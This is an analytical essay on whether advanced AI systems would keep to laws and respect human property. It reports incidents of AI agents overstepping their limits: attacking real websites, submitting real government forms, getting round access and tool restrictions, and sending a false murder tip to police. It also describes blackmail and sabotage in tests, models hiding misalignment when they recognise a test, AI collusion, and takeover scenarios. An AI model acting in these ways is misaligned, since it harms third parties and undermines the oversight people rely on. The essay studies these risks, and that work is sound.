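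A small experiment gives some reason to hope that AI systems can learn the principles behind rules. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes teaching a model its specification before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. The researchers gave two models different documents, one explaining a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability and the other explaining them by loyalty to America. They then trained both models on the same examples of those preferences. Each model went on to apply the value in its own document more widely. A developer might similarly get a model to learn why a law exists, and so to apply it to cases that the examples don't cover. But the models had no incentive to abandon their preferences, so the experiment provides much less evidence about whether a model would keep to a principle when it had an incentive not to.

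Some values may also stick better than others. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* considers a model that learns to fake good behaviour before it has learned everything in its specification. The values it really acquired would tend to be those that come up often early in training and need no advanced abilities to apply. "Do not steal" seems a better candidate than the law of fiduciary duty, since it appears so often in human writing. Forethought also considers a model that learns most of the values along with some unprincipled exceptions that earn it reward. Such an AI could be scrupulous about nearly everything and still cheat in situations where cheating was rewarded during training.

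O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could fine people who use AI henchmen and hold them liable. For high-stakes jobs, they would also require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it, much as the FBI generally will not hire convicted felons. Operators of large computing centres might refuse to run agents that lack this proof. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same scholars and many others, calls law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" technology.

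Proving that AI systems keep to laws and norms would require good tests, which are hard to design. *SpecEval* (2025) is about measuring whether models follow the documents their own developers wrote, but a model could do this perfectly and still break laws that those documents don't cover. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls for tests of legal compliance in realistic settings. *Superintelligence and Law* gives an example of what such tests might look for. A founder asks several agents to research a market, design a prototype and write a pitch for investors, then lets them work unsupervised. Without being told to do anything wrong, the agents might breach a website's terms, copy a patented design or publish fraudulent forecasts.

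### What developers now ask of their models

The nearest thing to legal alignment in commercial use is the document a developer trains its models on. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a way to make intended behaviour explicit to the public as well as in training. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the foundation of the new version is faithfulness to human intent, and its other four values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

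OpenAI's Model Spec treats law as a limit on how faithfully models follow instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, the businesses that build on its models give instructions within them, and users give instructions within what remains. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He notes that when OpenAI explains what its top-level rules, which no user can override, are meant to prevent, it now puts more emphasis on violations of "applicable laws" and less on physical harm. He thinks the reduced emphasis on physical harm is a mistake. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects down to a level that users can override. It asks models to respect both the letter and the spirit of a request, and to check with the user when he might not stand by it on reflection.

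Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised its document on how its models should behave, adding a principle about following relevant norms and explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, whose current version dates from January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Each approach has a weakness as support for the persistence assumption. A model that only follows rules would, as noted earlier, also follow a bad new one, while a model of good character may decide that a particular law does not deserve obedience, and nobody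 else may be able to check whether it is right.

Neither document is a statute, and a company can revise its specification whenever it likes, as OpenAI did twice between August and October 2026. If an AI keeps the law because its developer told it to, its lawfulness depends on the developer keeping that instruction in place.

### Would such documents carry the present order forward?

In part of his reply to *On owning galaxies*, Scott Alexander argued that such a revision would be hard to misuse. He considered whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could secretly retrain its models to serve him personally. Altman, he wrote, would have to replace the company's alignment team with people who were both corrupt and extremely competent, and retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone telling the government. He would also need a big enough lead that rival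 companies and countries could not stop him. Alexander compared the plot to a hospital chief trying to get his staff to poison the patients he dislikes, and remarked that Altman had not managed to keep earlier alignment teams from criticising him, quitting and founding competitors.

If nobody hijacks the specification, Alexander expects policymakers to ask their law-abiding superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, and to take the advice. The policymakers and the AI companies are rich and have a stake in the existing social order, so they would have little reason to abolish money or property.

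Other commenters thought Alexander was guarding against the wrong conspirators. They argued that a whole company might find it much easier than its chief executive would to turn an AI to its own advantage at everyone else's expense, since its staff would share in the proceeds. This is a good objection, because the obstacles Alexander describes are mostly people inside the company who would refuse, and they have less reason to refuse if they would benefit. But governments and rival companies would still be obstacles, and only a company far ahead of them could overcome them.

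The commenters disagreed more deeply about whether training on a specification works. One argued that models' cheating at programming tasks shows they have not absorbed their instructions, so the training will not carry over to new situations. Another replied that models generally follow the specification but have learned to make an exception for cheating because their training rewarded it. Changing the instructions they get during training greatly reduces the problem. Alexander agreed that present models are not fully aligned. He argued that if people survive, some way of aligning AI will have worked for much stronger systems, and he saw no reason why training on a specification was less likely than any other method to be the one that did.

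*On owning galaxies* answers that training a model on a specification is far from making it want to follow it. A model may behave well on requests like those in its training without understanding the specification, or understand it without caring about it. Developers also can't include in training the case that matters, in which the model really could escape or take over. The paper also argues that OpenAI wrote its specification for chatbots, so most of it is irrelevant to a superintelligence. For instance, OpenAI told its models not to pursue self-preservation or accumulate computing power, but it also wants automated researchers that pursue goals over long periods.

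OpenAI's later revision, in October, partly answers the complaint about chatbots. The document now covers agents that act in many settings and directly addresses human correction. This makes it more relevant to powerful AI but does not show that a powerful AI would want to follow it. Whether AIs would keep following such documents as they grow stronger depends on their training, and some of the evidence comes from how present models behave.

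### What the models have done

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. One published malicious software, another attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases Anthropic found in a wider search came from the same partner's tests. The models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released products.

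These cases are weak evidence that the models would knowingly break the law, just as an actor who fires a loaded gun because the crew told him it was a prop has not shown that he is willing to kill. But they do show that an AI's lawfulness can depend on what it believes about its situation. Anyone who could persuade a law-abiding AI that it was in a simulation might be able to use it to commit crimes.

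Anthropic's further disclosures on 9 October 2026 are more informative about ordinary work, because they came from a broader review. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that the company first reviewed records of cybersecurity tests, then added web searches, other training environments with internet access, and its own staff's use of Claude. The review found four kinds of unintended action: running commands on outside servers, submitting real forms, getting round restrictions on access to data, and getting round limits on Claude's own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local governments. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

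Anthropic classed most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it could have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final step, submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. ITmedia adds that Claude Mythos 5 got data from a website by completing the consent step itself. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications.

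The case that drew most attention was a false tip to the Philadelphia police. While practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a form for information about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic thought Claude had been making up sample content and had not meant to deceive anyone. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The model failed to fill this gap with social norms, as people do; a human temp would hardly need to be told not to send the police invented evidence about a murder.

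The AI systems in these cases more closely resemble an employee so intent on finishing a job that he never asks whether his method is allowed than either Holmes's bad man or Hart's law-abiding citizen. A bad man would have seen that a false tip brought him nothing. The employee's failing is less sinister than calculated crime and probably easier to train away, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will treat legal limits as reasons to stop.

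OpenAI's models have done similar things. The company disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that during a test one agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of these reports gives the rate at which a model breaks rules. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, so even a very reliable model would produce some incidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's online summary of Anthropic's published safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (separate pieces of output) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Those rates are low, but a widely used model produces many completions. At 0.01%, 100 million completions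 would include 10,000 in which the model got round a restriction. The figures also leave out anything the monitoring missed.

Behaviour varies a lot around the average. When testers started the models off with text already written for them, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25% of coding tests, compared with 40 to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Both models did far worse in these unfavourable circumstances than the everyday figures would suggest.

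Researchers have also set up situations in which a model might have its own reasons to disobey. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that leading models would take harmful actions in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In later case studies, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript, and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. Some acted to protect another model or to influence a test. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Newer models may be less willing to blackmail people, or the progress may be partly because they have learned how to behave in such tests.

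### Good behaviour under supervision

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that people can monitor, retrain and switch off. Good behaviour by these models is weak evidence of how a model would behave if people could not do those things.

An inspector can learn more about why a model obeys the law from a few tasks it believes are unsupervised than from many it knows are supervised. As an invented example, suppose the inspector thinks it equally likely that the model accepts the law and that it merely fears penalties. When the model knows it is being watched, it would keep the rules in 99.9% of tasks if it accepted the law and 99.8% if it only feared penalties. After 100 such tasks without a breach, the inspector should raise the probability that the model accepts the law from 50% to only about 52.5%. When the model is sure that nobody is watching, it would still keep the rules in 99.9%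 of tasks if it accepted the law, but in only 60% if it feared penalties. Ten of these tasks without a breach would raise the probability from 50% to more than 99%.

It is hard to verify that an AI system will keep to laws and norms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* cites research in which AI systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed their misalignment. As systems get better at this, passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence that they will comply outside it.

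A model that was only pretending to respect the law would try to avoid getting caught breaking it, so the form submissions and false tip look more like carelessness than strategy. They count against the view that present models have firmly accepted the law, but they don't suggest that the models are waiting for a chance to break it. If such incidents became rarer as models improved, training may have made the models more lawful, or the models may have become better at hiding breaches. Monitoring models and reading their internal workings would help to show which had happened.

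Researchers could also test for Hart's attitude more directly. They could give a model many chances to gain by breaking a rule, vary how likely detection seemed, and see whether the model complied less when detection seemed less likely, as a bad man would. If it complied as often when detection seemed impossible as when it seemed likely, that would be some evidence that it accepted the rule, provided it didn't suspect a test. But these temptations would be small compared with the chance to take control of a country, and a model that resisted them might still give in to the larger one.

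Moreover, the models in these tests are not the ones that would hold great power. Developers replace their models every few months, and a successor might not share its predecessor's habits even if the company trained it on the same document. The training method is more likely to carry over. If a method had produced law-abiding models over several generations, each much more capable than the last, that would justify more confidence than the good conduct of any single model.

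## Would AIs respect human property for fear of being next?

Training may fail to make AIs respect the law for its own sake, so anyone who relies on the persistence assumption would want a reason why even a purely selfish AI would leave people's property alone. The usual reason is trade, but trade stops protecting people once their labour is worth nothing to AIs. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even then, AIs with property of their own would not rob people, because each AI would fear being robbed next. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies instead on AIs and people gaining from dealing with each other.

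### Why nobody robs Alaska

Alaska's wealth, excluding what the federal government owns, is roughly $1 trillion. Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take it. Doing so would be illegal, but they have more than enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone would start to wonder whose property was next, and would work and invest less. Each of the other Americans would gain about $3,000, which is not much in return for making all property rights in the country uncertain.

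On this account, secure property is a focal point, and people who overturned existing ownership would have to fight over who owns what. An AI that helped to rob people would get a share of the loot, but it would then have to worry about losing its own property in the next redistribution. It would also find less to buy, since other AIs would have less reason to produce anything. Assadi applies this even to an AI that wants only paperclips. It would like to own the whole world, but if it could not conquer it alone, it might get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them.

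The more people own, the more AIs would have to fear being next to be deterred from robbing them. Suppose people own a share s of all wealth, and the AIs would divide that share in proportion to what each already has. Robbing people would increase each AI's wealth from 1 − s to 1, as a fraction of what it would have afterwards. If the robbery also added a chance x that the AI would later lose everything, its expected wealth would be 1 − x. So for an AI that cares only about expected wealth, the robbery pays if x is smaller than s. An added risk of 2% is enough to deter it if people own 1% of everything, but the added risk would have to be more than 90% if they own 90%.

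The argument therefore fits badly with Trammell and Patel's forecast, in which the richest people own approximately everything. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. People would then own so little that it would hardly be worth taking, which would make them much safer than if they owned nearly everything.

Alaska is weak evidence that fear of precedent protects property owners. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of his podcast on AI risk, Daniel Filan pointed out that Alaskans would put up some fight and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place. Assadi replied that weak groups can often harm a stronger one, as insurgents do, but he called Alaska a hypothetical and did not claim it as evidence. Alaskans also vote, work and have relatives in other states.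 Showing that fear of precedent is enough to protect owners would require an example of a weak, idle and unloved group whose property was still secure.

Assadi's historical evidence is the economic collapse that followed the Bolsheviks' seizures of property. But the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner in the country at once, so the collapse is a good reason not to abolish property in general and a much weaker reason not to rob one small group.

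### A legal system that AIs run

Sceptics often ask who would enforce human property rights against AIs more powerful than any human court. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, answers that other AIs would. He expects AIs to run future legal systems, but he also expects those systems to develop from today's and keep many of their features. Most people are largely selfish but still manage to restrain each other, and he sees no reason why AIs could not do the same.

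Barnett imagines a man, much like Holmes's bad man, who follows the spirit of the law as well as its letter because a reputation for exploiting loopholes would lose him business partners and might land him in prison. Most of the time his neighbours could not tell him from a good citizen, though he would sacrifice a stranger's life for a dollar if he could do so safely. Barnett argues that a society can function quite well with such people.

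The idea of descent helps explain why AIs would start out respecting human property. They are entering an economy in which people already own nearly everything. Assadi expects that for a long time AIs will outclass people at some tasks but still need them for others, so AIs would have to make contracts with people and with firms that people run. By the time AIs no longer needed people, their savings would be claims under the same law that protects human property. The weaknesses he listed in January 2026, such as trouble booking flights, may not last long, but his argument requires only that some gaps remain while AIs build up savings.

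However, a legal system can keep most of what it inherits and still drop the part that protects a particular group. American law grew out of English law, but the American constitution forbids titles of nobility. An aristocrat who had relied on legal continuity would have kept the protection of contract and trespass law but lost his noble privileges.

Barnett also argues that if AIs did decide to rob somebody, they might not single out humans. Larger models cost more to run, so he expects developers to make each AI only as capable as its job requires. The economy would then contain AIs of every level, some hardly more capable than people, with no obvious gap in ability at which to draw a line. Barnett suggests that a conflict between workers and property owners would be more natural, since such conflicts already exist. This example is not very reassuring, because people who lived entirely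 off their investments would be on the losing side of that conflict too.

Roko Mijic, another writer on AI risk, goes further, arguing that theft and murder destroy so much value that systems for preventing them arise almost anywhere. A cat food company that tried to conquer the world instead of making cat food would lose customers to competitors trying out new flavours, and would face governments that specialise in stopping coups. An AI firm that tried this would face every other AI firm, as well as governments with AIs of their own.

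Mijic later specified that secure property is an equilibrium among many players who are uncertain how power will shift, provided that they dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. This is more plausible than the claim that rules against theft arise almost anywhere, but it applies only to those who count as players. Theft can destroy value overall and still benefit the thieves if the victims are too weak to do anything about it. Mijic accepts that AIs could settle on a system that treats people as farmers treat livestock, but he thinks it would be hard to reach in small steps from the present one. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* argues instead that AIs could easily protect each other's property without protecting people's.

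### Drawing the line at those who produce nothing

Filan's main objection to Assadi was that property rights are useful because they let productive agents get on with their work. If people no longer produce anything, an economy loses little by leaving them out. AIs could adopt the rule that only those who do useful work keep their property. A working AI would have nothing to fear from that rule, so it would have no reason to stop working or investing.

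Assadi answered that robbing those who don't work is a bad rule for anyone who expects to stop working. Suppose that people have no jobs and that three grades of AI do all have jobs, with the A AIs the weakest, the B AIs better and the C AIs very good. If the AIs rob people for being useless, the A AIs are safe for the moment. But progress will probably make them useless too, and by then they will have savings. They would then be in the same position as the people were, under a rule they helped establish. The same goes for the B AIs, and for the C AIs if something better ever comes along.

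This is a good answer, and it makes the argument much stronger than it first appears. Over a long enough period, Filan's line, which seems to separate AIs from people, separates AIs from their own future selves.

The argument works only if AIs do become obsolete, and Filan suggested that engineers might be able to keep upgrading them. Developers can record what an AI learned from and inspect its workings in detail, and they could design it from the start to be easy to improve, whereas human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. An A AI that could expect to become a B AI, and then a C AI, would have much less reason to identify with people. Assadi asked why engineers could not upgrade people too, for example by running a digital copy of someone's brain. Perhaps they could, but if upgrading people were harder or slower than upgrading AIs, there would be a period in which AIs felt secure and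 people had already fallen behind.

An AI may also not mind being replaced. A human worker who loses his job to a younger one still wants to keep his house, but an AI that wanted only paperclips might gladly give everything it owned to a more capable successor with the same goal. Obsolescence would threaten such an AI only if its successor had a different goal.

Filan imagined that some AIs were so good that nothing would ever make them obsolete, and that they did 60% of the work, lesser AIs did the other 40%, and people did none. Assadi thought that the best AIs might still leave people's property alone, because the lesser AIs would see a robbery as a warning and might stage something like a general strike. Even if the best AIs could get through a strike, they would have to pay more for labour afterwards.

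Filan replied that the stronger AIs could instead destroy the lesser AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, a temptation no human conqueror has had. Assadi answered that the lesser AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that an economy will always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the winners would have to replace any they destroyed. The threat might deter an attack if the lesser AIs could carry it out, which depends on how well their computers were guarded. The need for small models is a weaker deterrent, because the winners could build replacements that owned nothing and had no wish to strike.

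### The comparison with pensioners

Retired people are the most familiar example of owners whose property is secure even though they don't work. Hanson reports in *Retiring Humans* that when he gave a talk to about 70 retirees, many thought only empathy stopped younger people from killing them and taking their things. He thinks they overlooked economic reasons for respecting property. Workers who robbed retirees would have to expect the same treatment when they retired, so they would have little reason to save.

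But voters know they will grow old, most have parents they love, and pensioners themselves vote. An AI will never become an elderly human and has no human parents. Assadi says he does not want to rely much on the comparison, because people have special norms about the old. He suggests that AIs might want to retire, as a founder works hard for ten years to spend the rest of his life on a yacht. He admits he has no idea whether they would, and a company that builds AIs to work would have little reason to give them that wish.

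Idle heirs are a better comparison in one respect, because their protection does not depend on other people expecting to be in their place. Most people will never inherit a fortune, yet they let heirs keep theirs, largely because the laws that protect everyone's savings also protect heirs' fortunes. But this protection requires the law to treat heirs like any other owners, and voters have often been willing to tax large inheritances.

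Whether AIs would reason as young workers do depends on how they would classify people. If they saw people as the first of many obsolete owners, each AI could expect to join that group, much as Grafen's young animals can expect to grow old. But no AI would ever join the group if they saw it simply as humans. A reader of Hanson's post made this objection, writing that robots would have a clear characteristic for telling insiders from outsiders, of a kind that present societies lack.

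### What the fear depends on

A little algebra makes it easier to see what Assadi's argument requires. Suppose an AI would gain g by helping to rob people now. Let S be the savings it would have when it became obsolete, p the chance that it ever does, and w the weight it gives to that later time, between 0 and 1. Let d be the amount by which taking part now raises the chance that others will take its savings then. Leaving aside any immediate damage to the economy, the AI does better to refrain if

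g ≤ p × w × d × S

With S = 100, p = 0.9, w = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the right-hand side is 27, so the AI would pass up any gain below that limit. If upgrades cut p, the chance of obsolescence, to 0.05, the limit falls to 1.5. For the limit to stay high, AIs must own property, no AI can be too dominant to ever be robbed, and progress must keep making AIs obsolete without reaching a final, settled state.

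No legal system yet lets an AI own property, so S is currently zero. Assadi would give the right to earn wages and hold property to AIs whose goals stay much the same from one situation to the next. He thought the models of early 2026 did not yet meet this condition. Filan asked why a company would pay to create an AI that could keep its own earnings. Assadi suggested that companies could train their AIs to want to hand over their wages, or that the law could give the developer a partial stake in the AI.

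Filan thought that a company able to train an AI to give away its wages could train it to do almost anything, so it would not need property rights to keep people safe. Assadi expects the values of AIs to drift over the generations, so training would protect people at first and property rights would protect them later. That is possible, but the transition could be difficult. An AI that gives away everything it earns has no savings to lose, so AIs would have to start accumulating wealth before their values had drifted far.

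The argument requires that no AI be dominant, which depends on takeoff speed. Assadi agrees that an AI able to kill everyone by itself and rebuild the economy in days would have no selfish reason not to steal everything. To judge how likely such an AI is, he uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, AI research speeds itself up and progress explodes; otherwise progress fizzles out. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the number has been above 1 in recent years. But chips and outside data have been growing along with research effort, and neither could grow fast enough to keep up with an explosion, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

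He guessed that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, so the figures are more a personal judgement than a measurement. He thinks most of the remaining danger comes from a fast takeoff, so someone who considers a fast takeoff likely could accept every step of his argument and still expect it to be of little use.

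Having many AIs prevents any one of them from dominating, but if a million AIs are deciding whether to rob people, each one's choice hardly affects the precedent. With d at 0.001 and the other numbers at their original values, the limit is 0.045. Each AI might wish that the robbery would not happen and still take its share once it looked likely. The fear of being next therefore gives AIs a reason to want robbers punished, but somebody still has to punish them, as the buyers do by boycotting in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

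People's treatment of animals suggests that individuals rarely change their behavior to set a precedent that might protect them much later. Filan observed that people do not spare pigs in the hope that AIs will spare people, and that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi replied that pigs are not party to any agreement against killing, and that most people have never thought about the matter, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Both differences are real, but people who work on AI risk have thought about AI a great deal, and most still eat meat, perhaps because they doubt that one person's diet would influence an AI.

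Having more AIs also makes it more likely that one will try to rob people. Filan supposed that robbing people was not quite worth it for any AI, but that each had a 0.5% chance of trying anyway. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back, because the security of property they had been protecting would already be damaged. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and said AIs might police each other to prevent it.

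### If progress comes to an end

Fear of being next can protect human property only if each generation of AIs thinks it may be replaced. Suppose every AI knows that some generation will be the last. That generation can safely rob everyone who has retired, unless lesser AIs can stop it. The generation before it will expect to lose its savings however it behaves, so it gains nothing by sparing people. The same reasoning applies to the generation before that, and so on back to the first AIs strong enough to rob anyone. If the AIs don't know when progress will end, fear can still restrain them, because each generation has a fair chance of being replaced.

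Filan thought that engineers might eventually get as much intelligence out of each atom as physics allows. Assadi replied that fashions would still change, so the AIs that were best at making one kind of children's bracelet might be replaced when children wanted another kind, even if neither the old AIs nor the new ones could be made more intelligent. He called this speculative. An AI that intelligent could probably learn to make the new kind of bracelet too.

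A critic of Barnett's raised the related objection that once AIs had discovered all the technology there is, they could foresee every remaining shock to their economy and politics. They could then work out in advance whether robbing people would ever harm them, and if it would not, they would have no reason to fear setting a precedent. Such foresight would be hard, because each AI would have to predict the behaviour of rivals as clever as itself, some of which would be trying to mislead it. But an AI could decide to rob people without foreseeing everything, if it became confident enough of its own position that the expected loss was smaller than the gain.

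A very distant end to progress might not matter much to people alive today, but AIs could reach it quickly by human standards. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated human minds that run far faster than brains. He hopes that ordinary humans will live as its retirees. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in 2016 that these minds would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, he calculated, the chance would be about 40% per human year. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after that era, which might last a year or two.

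Caplan's figure implies about 100 generations a year, each with an independent chance of turning on people. If the fear of being next held AIs back, the hundredth generation might be no more tempted than the first, and the danger would not build up with each generation. But that year would also include 100 generations of research, which could produce AIs that nothing would replace while the human retirees were still alive.

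## Could AIs agree on a law that leaves people out?

AIs' fear of being robbed next protects people only if AIs see robbing people as a precedent for robbing AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would not. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose for the sake of argument that many AIs live together under something like property law, and ask why that law would cover people. Two AIs making a treaty could agree on what belongs to each of them and promise not to touch each other's things without a bargain. They would not need to declare that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to resist.

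### The hen and the mice

If one AI stole from people, other AIs might conclude that it was a thief and refuse to work with it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that you would not call a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. An AI could likewise respect other AIs' property and ignore humans' property without being inconsistent.

Readers debated a similar point in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. One thought that an AI that killed its makers would look like a bad partner to any other AI it later met, and that sparing people would be an easy way to look like a good one. Another replied that killing people would only be "defecting against cooperate-bot", meaning exploiting a player who cooperates no matter what others do. Seeing this tells an observer little about how the exploiter treats those who can retaliate. The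 discussion then returned to Assadi's position that an AI that might itself be helpless one day would still take note of the killing.

The comparison with the hen leaves out that the farmer owns her. When he takes her eggs, he breaks no rule that his neighbours rely on, though they would think differently of him if he took eggs from their barns. But an AI that robbed people would break a rule that other AIs relied on for their own contracts, unless the AIs had already agreed on a new one. The argument works only if they make that change together.

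Yudkowsky and Soares use a second comparison to explain why AIs would agree on such a law. In it, a city's laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. The city's humans must obey. You can predict that the humans will end up with nearly all the real power, without knowing when the revolution will happen or what form of government will follow, because the starting arrangement is so unstable.

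This is hard to dispute as a prediction about who would govern, but it is less decisive about property. Suppose the mice owned one grain store and governed nothing. The humans might leave the store alone for years, since the grain would hardly be worth the trouble of changing the law. So the mouse city is a strong reason to doubt that people would continue to own and run most of the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would keep enough to live on. Still, nobody in the city would have much reason to defend the grain store if someone wanted it.

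### How many AIs there would be

All this assumes that there will be several AIs to make a treaty, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider hard to predict. A single AI might use an early breakthrough to dominate its competitors, and then it would need no law. Several AIs might together build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or they might fuse their minds to avoid the losses of competing. Hanson, in *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system and so escape the checks that competition imposes.

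The disagreement is partly about what counts as one AI. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any amount of machinery as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By this definition, a million copies of a model count as one AI if they all work towards the same end, but as a million AIs if each tries to get rich.

Roko Mijic pictures an economy in which countless AI firms restrain each other. One reply to him was that the AIs in those firms might be instances of a few models secretly pursuing their own goals. Two copies of an AI that wants paperclips, for example, would not care which of them owned the factory. Firms and markets work as they do because their members want different things, so they would not restrain members strongly inclined to collude.

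Mijic answered that people do this too. For example, a clique takes over hiring at a technology company, hires only its own kind and strips the company of value. He would deal with AI cliques the way one might deal with human ones, by identifying the models that scheme together and excluding them from the economy. He thinks this would not be very difficult because schemers tend to start early and scheme often. That may be true of clumsy schemers, but a capable model that expected to be excluded would have good reason to wait. Excluding it would also be painful if it did a third of the world's work.

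### Reading each other's minds

People often fail to reach agreements that would benefit everyone because they can't tell whether the other side will keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have ways around this problem that humans don't. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it intends to steal. If their current designs are too hard to read, the two could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust.

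Open-source game theory is the mathematical theory of agents that can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) develops it for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Ordinary selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

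Suppose instead that each player submits a program, which reads the other's program before choosing. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Each can therefore trust the other to cooperate without a court, a reputation or the prospect of dealing with each other again.

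CliqueBot defects if even one character of the other program's code differs from its own. The more flexible DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. If the length limit is generous enough, two DupocBots find these proofs and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate.

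Programs like these show how a law could leave people out without anyone being hostile to them. A person cannot submit source code. CliqueBot would defect against every human because no human is a copy of it, and DupocBot would too, because it could not prove anything about a human's next move. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if an AI offered to build a new AI that it and humanity could both trust, people could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

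Mutual inspection would also weaken an AI's fear of being robbed next. In the last section's example, an AI would pass up any gain below 27, partly because robbing people added 0.6 to the chance that others would later take its savings. If the AI could inspect the others and see that they would rob humans but never AIs, that added chance might fall to 0.01, and the AI would then pass up only gains below 0.45.

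But the AI can inspect only minds that already exist, and Assadi's argument is about more capable AIs, not yet built, that might rob it after it becomes obsolete. To be safe from them, today's AIs would have to control how their successors turn out, perhaps through an enforcer that outlasts them all.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi doubts that AIs could do any of this reliably. He notes that a neural network is opaque even to itself, and more like a brain than like software that one can check line by line. He is unsure that sharing a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would give AIs much advantage over humans, whose brains other people can scan. Experience with much simpler programs supports some of this caution. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code before playing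 the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

However, AIs might not need complete information about each other to coordinate. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, for example little more than that both come from the same company. Programs with more information could sustain more cooperation, so coordination among AIs could improve gradually as their tools for inspecting each other improved. Assadi's objection is also about today's networks, and wouldn't apply to AIs that had redesigned themselves to be easy to inspect.

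### Secrets and treaty bots

Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, for two reasons that Assadi takes from bargaining theory. They may have private information, such as how strong they are, that they can't reveal without giving up an advantage. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Two AIs dividing the proceeds of a robbery would face both problems, since each would want to exaggerate its strength and might later want the other's share.

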